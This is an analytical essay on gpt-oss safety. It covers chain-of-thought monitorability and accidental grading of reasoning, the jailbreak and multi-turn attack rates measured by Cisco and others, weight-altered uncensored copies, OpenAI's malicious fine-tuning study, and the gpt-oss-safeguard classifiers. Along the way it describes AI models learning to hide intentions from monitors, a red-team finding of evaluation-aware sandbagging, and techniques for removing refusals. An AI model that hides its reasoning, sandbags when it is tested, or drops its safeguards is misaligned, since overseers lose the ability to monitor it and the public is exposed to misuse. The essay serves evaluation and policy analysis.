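OpenAI cites these results in the gpt-oss model card and says it hopes developers will build their own monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to private thinking. Reinforcement learning does not penalize anything the model writes there, so the model has no incentive to disguise its plans.

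The raw reasoning can be unfit to show users. The model card mentions invented facts and policy violations, and OpenAI also warns that the reasoning may include information the model was told to keep out of its answer. It adds that gpt-oss-120b often disobeys instructions in its chain of thought while following them in its output. A tutoring app that must give only hints could therefore reveal the full solution if it displayed the reasoning.

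Baker and colleagues give another reason not to show users the raw reasoning. A company that displays this text has to make it comply with the company's usage policies. The obvious way is to train on the text, which could teach the model to hide its intentions. Showing users a summary written by a separate model avoids this problem.

### The conflict with deliberative alignment

OpenAI's description of gpt-oss is hard to reconcile with its description of deliberative alignment. In the launch post, OpenAI says that it used deliberative alignment and that it "did not put any direct supervision on the CoT" (chain of thought). But when OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, it said that the chain of thought "is supervised in addition to other model output" during fine-tuning.

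The two statements are compatible if "direct" refers only to scoring the reasoning during reinforcement learning, which Baker and colleagues had found to be risky. Fine-tuning probably puts less pressure on the reasoning, because it gives the model examples to imitate but doesn't penalise it for what it writes in its own attempts. However, it still trains the model on the text of the reasoning.

If OpenAI followed its published method, gpt-oss models refer to policy in their reasoning because OpenAI trained them to. These references are probably the least spontaneous part of the chain of thought. A developer has better grounds for monitoring the reasoning for signs of cheating on a programming task than for treating a cited policy as the reason for a refusal.

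The model card doesn't resolve the question. It doesn't say whether the fine-tuning examples for gpt-oss included reasoning about policy, or how OpenAI selected them. It also doesn't say whether OpenAI trained the models on a teacher model's chains of thought as well as its answers, or whether the graders used in reinforcement learning had access to the reasoning.

OpenAI has since built an automatic detection system, run it on past training runs, and found that some of its graders could see reasoning that it meant to hide from them. The problem affected several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. In a 2026 report, OpenAI concluded that the accident probably hadn't made the models' reasoning much harder to monitor. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer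 mostly agreed, but thought that the evidence couldn't exclude subtle effects, such as a model learning not to mention a goal its developers wouldn't want.

The review doesn't mention gpt-oss, but it describes two other influences as at least as important as the accident. A model fine-tuned on an earlier model's outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor, and training that scores only the answers can still change the reasoning that precedes them. Training for gpt-oss included reinforcement learning on answers, so the second influence could apply even if no grader ever saw the model's chain of thought.

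## How quickly did users get round the refusals?

Users got round the refusals within hours. Sam Altman announced gpt-oss at 10 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 5 August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That evening Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user known for jailbreaking new models as soon as they come out, posted outputs that gpt-oss should have refused to write. By the next day, someone had published a copy of gpt-oss-20b with altered weights, meant to remove the refusals altogether.

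*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from altered copies of a model. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so someone has to find wording that works, and the model still refuses the same request when asked plainly. With an altered copy, one person changes the weights, and everyone who downloads the result gets a model that is much less likely to refuse. Sokhansanj adds that a provider may be able to patch a jailbreak, though OpenAI can't do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

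### How a model can score above 0.96 and fail on its first day

In OpenAI's StrongReject tests, both models resisted at least 96% of known jailbreaks in every category. Pliny's success doesn't contradict those scores, which estimate how often a fixed set of known attempts fails. A screenshot of a jailbroken answer shows only that one attempt worked, and even a model that rarely fails can be jailbroken on its first evening if people try often enough.

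Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so

*chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%*.

Thirty-five attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. If 4% of attempts succeed, which corresponds to gpt-oss-20b's lowest StrongReject score, 100 attempts give a 98% chance. One person could make 100 attempts in an evening, and many people were trying on release day.

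Real attempts aren't independent. If the model identifies a prompt as a trick, it will probably do so again, so repeating the prompt helps less than the formula predicts. But a skilled jailbreaker learns from each refusal and can come up with approaches that no existing test contains.

Once one person finds a jailbreak that works, others can copy the prompt. Mowshowitz quotes a user who claimed, within days of the release, to have one that worked "nearly every single time". If that was true, an attacker who had read the post would have succeeded far more than 2% of the time, even though the model's average score against older techniques hadn't changed.

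A screenshot also leaves out earlier failed attempts. Mowshowitz remarks that gpt-oss took Pliny "a nonzero amount of effort", which is mild praise for the model because Pliny usually succeeds quickly. A screenshot doesn't show whether the answer was correct or useful, either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that public jailbreaks often made that model's replies less detailed. The same could be true of some jailbroken gpt-oss answers.

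### Independent jailbreak rates

The most detailed outside measurements come from Cisco, a networking and security company. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, sent 1,024 separate adversarial prompts to each of eight open-weight models. gpt-oss-20b failed on about 65 of them (6.35%), tying with Microsoft's Phi-4 for the lowest failure rate.

They also ran attacks over several messages, which let the attacker adapt to the model's replies. In these, gpt-oss-20b failed 39.66% of the time. Only Google's tiny Gemma 3 1B did better, at 25.86%, and the worst model failed 92.78% of the time. The attacks used five broad strategies, and gpt-oss-20b's failure rate was between 36% and 43% for each, so its weakness in these conversations doesn't seem to come from one particular strategy.

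Chang and colleagues write that their results for gpt-oss-20b "aligned closely" with OpenAI's own jailbreak scores. This overstates the match even for the single prompts, since OpenAI's scores imply a failure rate of between 1.8% and 4.0%. The two tests also count different failures. Cisco's includes revealing a confidential system prompt, for example, which OpenAI tests separately. OpenAI's StrongReject results include no figure comparable to the 39.66%.

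In 2026 Cisco tested gpt-oss-20b again, along with the larger model, and got much higher rates.

| Cisco's test | Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Longer conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| 2025 | Average of all eight models | 13.11% | 64.21% |
| 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |

Both of gpt-oss-20b's rates roughly doubled. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tests or the way Cisco ran them. This is a good reason not to quote any of these numbers as "the" jailbreak rate of gpt-oss. The 2026 test may also have been small, since Cisco's percentages for longer conversations are consistent with only 98 conversations per model. That would give a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points.

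In both rounds, Cisco tested the models without the filters that a careful developer would add. It sells such filters and recommends them in both publications, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. A language model judged the replies in the 2025 test, and Chang and colleagues warn that some of its verdicts may be wrong. Comparisons within one round are more reliable than the absolute rates. They suggest that gpt-oss-20b was harder to jailbreak than most open models of 2025, that gpt-oss-120b is harder still, and that both are much easier to jailbreak over a long conversation than with a single prompt.

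CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, also used gpt-oss as one of four American reference models in its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most resistant DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

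That 8% is a combined figure, and NIST doesn't specify in its announcement which of the four models it covers. The other three (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4) are closed, so gpt-oss's own rate could be much higher or lower. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models. Neither source gives a separate result for gpt-oss, but if it falls in that range, it resisted the jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's models did.

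### Two opposite verdicts

After about 15 hours of trying to break gpt-oss-20b, Roe and colleagues called it "exceptionally robust to black-box jailbreaks", which are attacks that use only prompts. But the programmer Eric Hartford wrote that gpt-oss-120b is "hilariously easy to jailbreak".

Model size can't explain the disagreement, because Cisco found the larger model harder to jailbreak. Roe and colleagues were reporting on their own attempts, whereas Hartford made his remark in passing while defending DeepSeek against CAISI's report. Hartford makes the Dolphin family of open models, which don't have the usual refusals. He complains in the same post that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open.

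Compared with other open models, gpt-oss did well. In Cisco's 2025 test, gpt-oss-20b's single-prompt failure rate was about half the average, and gpt-oss-120b ranked near the top in Reflection AI's test of harmful requests. If success means that nobody ever gets a forbidden answer, gpt-oss's training failed at once, since even OpenAI's own scores were below 1.000, but no current language model meets that standard. Roe and colleagues' verdict is the better supported one for single prompts. It seems too favourable for longer conversations, where persistent attackers succeeded in somewhere between 40% and 80% of Cisco's attempts.

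### OpenAI's red-teaming challenge

On the day of the release, OpenAI also invited the public to find more failures through a red-teaming challenge, in which people test a system by attacking it. The challenge ran on Kaggle, a data science competition website, and had a $500,000 prize fund. It targeted only gpt-oss-20b, although Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, describes it as covering both models.

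OpenAI wanted vulnerabilities that nobody had already identified, which made the contest a useful complement to StrongReject, which contains only known techniques. A team could submit up to five distinct issues, according to a listing titled *Red-Teaming Challenge*. Each team had to supply reproducible findings and describe its strategy, tools, threat analysis and lessons learned.

The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Academic studies of attacks on reasoning-based safety training have found systematic weaknesses in it. One of these studies was by a team from the centre that placed in the contest's top 20.

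Several successful entries tested more than simple requests for forbidden content. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* names a project that got past the instruction hierarchy as a favourite from the closing symposium. ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that the blogger's own work, which received an honourable mention, found the model's obedience to the hierarchy brittle, among other things. Both results are consistent with gpt-oss's weak scores on the hierarchy tests in the model card.

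The judges were more interested in another part of ndurner's entry, on what they called "evaluation-aware sandbagging". Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability. The entry reported that gpt-oss-20b behaved inconsistently when there were signs that it was being evaluated. If this is common, it is a problem for every score in this field, because models may behave differently in tests than in use. A single competition entry can't show how common it is.

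Holistic AI, an AI governance software company, was among the ten winners. It concluded from its entry that organisations need to oversee both the model and the whole system built around it, including its tools. The company sells this kind of oversight, but the argument is sound, because a model that browses the web or runs code can do harm through its actions even when its final answer breaks no content policy.

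The contest can't provide a failure rate, because the teams were looking for failures and had no reason to submit attempts that gpt-oss resisted. It also started too late to improve the model people were downloading, though OpenAI could use the findings to train later models, and developers could test their own copies against them.

### Altered copies

Users don't need a jailbreak if they can download a copy of the model that has been altered to stop refusing. The earliest such copy of gpt-oss-20b in the catalogue of PromptLayer, a software company, dates from 6 August 2025, one day after the release. PromptLayer lists 37,000 downloads for it and 52,000 for a version of it that another user repackaged for home computers and published on 7 August. A third publisher's Hugging Face page lists three more altered versions of gpt-oss-20b, with about 57,200, 14,200 and 215 downloads.

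These counts show real demand, but they can't be added up to give a number of users. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but doesn't publish how many people made them, and Sokhansanj points out that someone who starts the model on a fresh cloud machine may download it again. Hugging Face also offers both monthly and all-time counts, and the numbers above may be monthly, in which case the all-time totals would be higher. The counts also don't show why people downloaded the models. Some people want a model that writes violent fiction or answers security questions without a lecture, and others want help with crime.

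None of these sources measures how often the altered gpt-oss copies comply. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models from various families on unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models, and smaller altered models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. Models with altered weights therefore usually comply without a special prompt, though they may still refuse some requests.

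Hosting companies seldom offer these altered models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter. Most people who want an altered copy therefore have to run it themselves. This is fairly easy with gpt-oss-20b because the model is small.

Removing an altered copy from Hugging Face doesn't remove the versions that other people have made from it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on the site between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions of such models, about 2.4 for each original. The publisher of the 6 August gpt-oss copy released 192 altered models from many families, and others made about 1,800 compressed versions of them, more than nine for each. The exact totals are uncertain because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its work against human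 judgements.

10a Labs also found that three accounts had published 52% of the compressed versions. Acting against a few large accounts would therefore affect more copies than acting against the many people who alter models, but it would not affect files that people had already saved or reposted. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed models, but 10a Labs says copies are still circulating.

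The first altered copy of gpt-oss-20b appeared one day after the model's release. When gpt-oss came out, Mowshowitz doubted that any developer's safety work on an open model could survive two days of people on the internet trying to remove it. Prompt-based tests can't measure what people can do by altering a model, so CAISI, in its report on GLM-5.2, treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

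## Why did OpenAI release the models if the refusals could be removed?

OpenAI expected people to remove the refusals and had already removed them from the larger model in its own tests. Its case for publishing the weights therefore depends on how much harm someone could do with the models once the refusals are gone.

The argument is roughly that attackers can retrain an open model, so the good behaviour of the released version is a poor guide to the worst they could get out of it. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI itself should retrain the model, with better tools than most attackers have. If the result is still below High capability, the release shouldn't make severe harm much easier. And if other open models can already do nearly as much, an attacker gains little from one more.

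A model reaches the High capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework when it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, that means giving novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat.

The argument covers only severe harm. Someone who wants an altered copy of gpt-oss to write threats or scam emails doesn't need a High-capability model. By publishing the weights, OpenAI accepted that such people would get a model that helps them.

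Few people dispute that attackers can remove the refusals. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Other researchers have tried to make models resist retraining, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo these techniques too, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

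### OpenAI plays the attacker

When Google and Meta released earlier open models, they estimated the danger by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that this tests only the version the developer publishes. Wallace and his colleagues at OpenAI instead used malicious fine-tuning, which means training gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

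OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning experts, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. They also assumed the attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI began with anti-refusal training, which used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%. It still did as well as before on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so an attacker can remove the refusals without making the model less capable.

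The researchers then trained specialised versions of the model. For biology, they gave it specialist questions and practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking contests, in which competitors break into deliberately vulnerable programs. The researchers used the same software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, so the attack was probably better than most real ones would be.

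The researchers worked only with gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. They also left out AI self-improvement, the third risk the framework tracks, because the model was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI did not release the altered weights, and the researchers published only an outline of the training.

### What the altered models could do

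The table compares the altered versions of gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models and with o3, which was one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability in both fields.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point higher on one, lower on three | Between level and clearly ahead, depending on the test |
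| SecureBio's four biology tests | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | No comparison |
| Simulated computer networks, without help | Both 0% | No comparison |

In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests as a stand-in for a jailbroken o3. The scores of their altered gpt-oss rose substantially during training, partly because it had stopped refusing. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it declined to answer, while the altered version did better than the human experts. The altered version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training data aimed at that weakness.

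The model card's results differ slightly from the paper's, with o3 ahead on the one test where the paper reports a one-point lead for gpt-oss. The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss instead of the released one, and a one-point difference in either direction hardly matters.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its four tests in partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's model card reports that SecureBio also examined the altered model in other ways, including by hand, and found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall. SecureBio couldn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished. OpenAI compared those two models with gpt-oss and found them competitive with the altered version in biology.

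The cybersecurity training had very little effect. The altered model may have done slightly better on professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In the five simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole operation, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without help. A human professional could probably complete all five.

One reason is that the released gpt-oss had never refused these cybersecurity tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't help. The web browser didn't help much either. The altered model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points.

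Attackers can also try repeatedly. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching for flaws in a private copy of the software, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

These results support OpenAI's conclusion about cybersecurity, at least for mid-2025. But when every model scores 0% on a test, the test can't show whether any of them was close to succeeding.

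### Why halving the biology data made no visible difference

OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters on the pretraining data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology-related sources. Unlike refusals, these protections should survive anti-refusal training.

To see whether halving the data had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved it. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training. The two models are about equally good at general science and mathematics, so gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the missing data mattered, but it did no worse than o4-mini.

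The researchers' hopeful interpretation is that an attacker may also gain little by putting the filtered documents back, but they didn't test this. They list doing so among the changes that might have made their altered model more dangerous.

In the same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results from filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some of them removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. They used a keyword list to find suspect documents. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of these and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version, which skipped this check, removed about 8% of all pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless biology.

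The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on tests of the targeted subjects but did as well on other tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with protections added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text quickly broke those added protections but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

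The most obvious explanation for the different results is that the two teams removed different amounts of data. A model trained on half the data about a subject may still learn most of the basic facts, as a person would from reading half the textbooks. gpt-oss-120b may also have learned more from the data that remained, because it has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained on trillions of tokens instead of 550 billion.

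In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it. They say that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the comparison with o4-mini tests only the halving. OpenAI doesn't say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the older GPT-4o filters. If it had, the comparison can't show whether those filters worked. OpenAI also hasn't said how much those filters removed.

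Even thorough filtering has limits. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and none of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. This is a realistic concern for gpt-oss, which can search the web. The evidence is also limited, because the study used small models and multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge. Filtering also seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour, so it wouldn't make an open model's refusals any harder to remove.

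O'Brien and colleagues suspect that getting good data would be harder for an attacker than getting computing power. The relatively harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. The attacker in OpenAI's study could afford that, unlike many amateurs.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its malicious fine-tuning before the release: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour-long Q&A with OpenAI's researchers.

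Together, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it strengthened the simulated attack by adding training data on laboratory errors, and improved its testing by creating a new test from procedures that aren't available online. It rejected a suggestion that all its tests use a more elaborate method of choosing among several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

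METR made 17 of the recommendations. It took the model card to mean that OpenAI had adopted nine of them, but METR's own table adds up to eight. METR thought OpenAI had fully carried out five of its six most urgent points and partly addressed the sixth.

The sixth, more serious, was METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability. OpenAI has not published any. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI describes the final decision as holistic and says it also considers threats and safeguards.

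According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. It fell short on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also fell short on the new test that OpenAI added during the review. A verdict of "below High" therefore depended heavily on these two tests. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, arguing that this would leave a large gap.

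METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its statement before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential. The reference was about the High thresholds, the one urgent point METR considered unresolved, and outsiders can't judge how important the reference was.

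The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the simulated attack seriously, but it isn't an outside endorsement of the release.

### How strong is the argument?

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with. Retraining would probably have made those models more dangerous too, so the study is likely to exaggerate how far gpt-oss moved ahead of them. The difference in treatment therefore does little to weaken OpenAI's conclusion.

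A better objection is that the comparison depended on timing. SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model it tested. OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models in biology relied partly on Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which both came out after June. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in June, as it first planned, its case would have been weaker.

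The tests are only proxies for how much a model could help an attacker. Most consist of harmless questions about steps that an attacker would find difficult. A model could do well on them and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, or it could help with something that no question covers. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools simple. A real attacker might do better, so the maximum capability they measured is only an estimate.

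Being slightly below o3 also isn't very reassuring if o3 itself might be dangerous. Two months before gpt-oss came out, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that anyone could confidently rule out dangerous biological assistance from o3 (*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, 2025). OpenAI's o3 outperformed expert virologists on what he considered the best public test, and he put the chance that a well-prepared version was above the dangerous level at perhaps 35%.

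OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss adds little for an attacker who can jailbreak o3, which was already available. That argument holds only while o3's safeguards are weak, and OpenAI can still strengthen them because it runs o3 itself.

Greenblatt also shows that the decision can depend on benefits as well as risk. He guessed that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic. He thought releasing them might still do more good than harm, by helping outside researchers study AI safety and making the public more aware of what AI can do. His numbers are very uncertain, and many people would not accept that many deaths for those benefits. OpenAI didn't make this argument for gpt-oss, since it argued that the model was less capable than the ones Greenblatt described.

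The objection that worries me-too releases most directly is one that the researchers raise themselves.

A me-too release is one that a developer justifies by pointing to similar models that are already available. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test and serious danger begins at 60. A developer releases a model that scores 43 and correctly says it adds only three points. If six more developers do the same in turn, the best score reaches 61, even though each release added only three points.

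Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as added, or marginal, risk. OpenAI did this by checking whether the altered gpt-oss reached High. This check would stop the gradual rise in risk if every developer made it and used a sensible threshold. But outsiders can't judge OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI hasn't published it. That makes METR's complaint about the criteria more important than its place in a list of 17 recommendations suggests.

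The study also leaves out some ways a release could add risk. gpt-oss is cheap to run for its ability, and the researchers admit that ease of use could make one model riskier than another with the same scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may use open models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3, so attackers could plausibly use gpt-oss this way.

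On balance, OpenAI had good grounds for thinking that gpt-oss would add little to the risk of severe harm in August 2025. It had weaker evidence that the altered model was safely below a dangerous level in biology. The researchers seem to have become slightly more careful in their wording. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* first said that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the 2026 conference version instead says that the results led the researchers to believe the "net new harm" was limited.

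### The argument in late 2026

Newer open models have strengthened the marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, because an attacker who wants the most capable open model would no longer choose one from August 2025. They also make the worry that small steps add up more pressing, since each release raises the baseline against which developers compare the next.

Open models still trail the best closed ones by a wide margin in some tests. American and British government institutes assessed Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The evidence on biology is less reassuring. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers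 crack its safety limits* (2026) reports that in September, researchers who had got past Kimi's safeguards obtained advice on biological weapons. This doesn't prove that a novice could use the advice.

Removing safeguards, which once took time and expertise, has also become easier. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes it as far more accessible and popular than it was even months earlier. OpenAI's assumption that people would remove the refusals has held up well. The well-funded, expert attacker it chose to consider now seems more relevant to the specialised training that follows than to removing the refusals, which many ordinary users can do.

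The best-known case of apparent misuse of gpt-oss turned out to be research. In August 2025, the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write parts of its code as it ran. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first AI-powered ransomware* reported the discovery, and SC Media quoted ESET as cautioning that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work.

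PromptLock was part of an academic study, as Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* later explained. The study was probably *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which showed that modest open-weight models could run such an attack under controlled conditions. The researchers left out several abilities that real attackers would want. PromptLock is therefore evidence that gpt-oss could assist with crime, but not that criminals had used it. It also illustrates that a model can be useful for ransomware while remaining far below High capability, which OpenAI's argument leaves out.

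A lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and nobody monitors how most of those copies are used. Vicens reports in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that in January 2026 researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the large companies' controls, hundreds of them with the safeguards removed. The report doesn't single out gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open models have not yet caused widespread catastrophic misuse, but warns against treating this as proof that they are safe.

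OpenAI's method has had more lasting influence than its conclusion about one model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning before any frontier open-weight release. It also calls for developers to test changes that OpenAI's study didn't cover, such as merging a model with another or editing its weights directly.

Developers still largely decide for themselves whether to run such tests. The American government has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. A developer whose altered model reached that level could no longer use OpenAI's argument, and would have to either find a protection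 that survives retraining or keep the weights private.

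## Does policy reasoning work better when the policy is supplied with the request?

On 29 October 2025, twelve weeks after gpt-oss, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, versions of the gpt-oss models further trained to label text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer gives the model a policy and the content to label, such as a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict under that policy.

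gpt-oss has to recall OpenAI's policy from its weights and decide whether to answer a request. gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that anyone can write, and judges text that it doesn't have to answer. The policy needn't concern safety at all. A site that publishes product reviews could use it to look for fake ones.

The safeguard models are also trained differently from gpt-oss. OpenAI based them on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained by rewarding a model for matching human experts' correct judgements on labelling tasks. A safeguard model has to learn to apply rules it may never have seen before, but unlike gpt-oss, it doesn't need to memorise any particular policy, because the policy is in every prompt.

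Ordinary moderation classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples instead, and developers have to retrain them whenever the policy changes.

### Editing a rule

Suppose a forum for a multiplayer game writes a short policy telling the model to label a post 1 if it tells players how to cheat, and 0 if it reports a bug or complains about cheaters. The template in *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, a guide from LM Studio, which makes software for running models at home, uses the same two labels.

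A user then posts: "If you crouch by the crane on the harbour map, you can shoot through the wall. People are winning every round with it. Please fix this!" The post reports a bug but also explains how to exploit it. The model might reason that the writer wants the bug fixed and that the policy allows bug reports, and so label the post 0.

A week later, half the forum is crouching by the crane to use the bug. The moderators add a sentence saying that a public bug report counts as cheating advice if it explains how to use the bug. The model should now label the same post 1, without new examples or changes to its weights. If the label is still 0, the moderators can read the model's reasoning and reword the rule.

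Guard models don't always follow such edits. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tested a different model, which checks the actions of AI agents, by changing rules such as who may receive data and how long to keep it. In 21 of the 30 cases where the answer should have changed, the model picked the right option both before and after the edit. A separate safe-or-unsafe output got all 30 right, but it kept marking six permitted actions as unsafe. The model did worse when the researchers split a category into subtypes, getting all four of the actions that needed the new subtypes wrong.

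### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model receives several policies at once and labels each piece of text under all of them. An answer counts as correct only if every label matches the reference.

OpenAI also used two public datasets, its own moderation set from 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot. It reports F1 scores for these. If precision is the share of flagged texts that really are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the model flags, then

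*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

| Model | All policies labelled correctly | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
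| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The extra training clearly helped on the first test, raising the larger model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller's by 11.5. OpenAI finds it "especially surprising" that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking. The larger model leads it by three points, but the smaller leads by only 0.4, which is too little to mean much.

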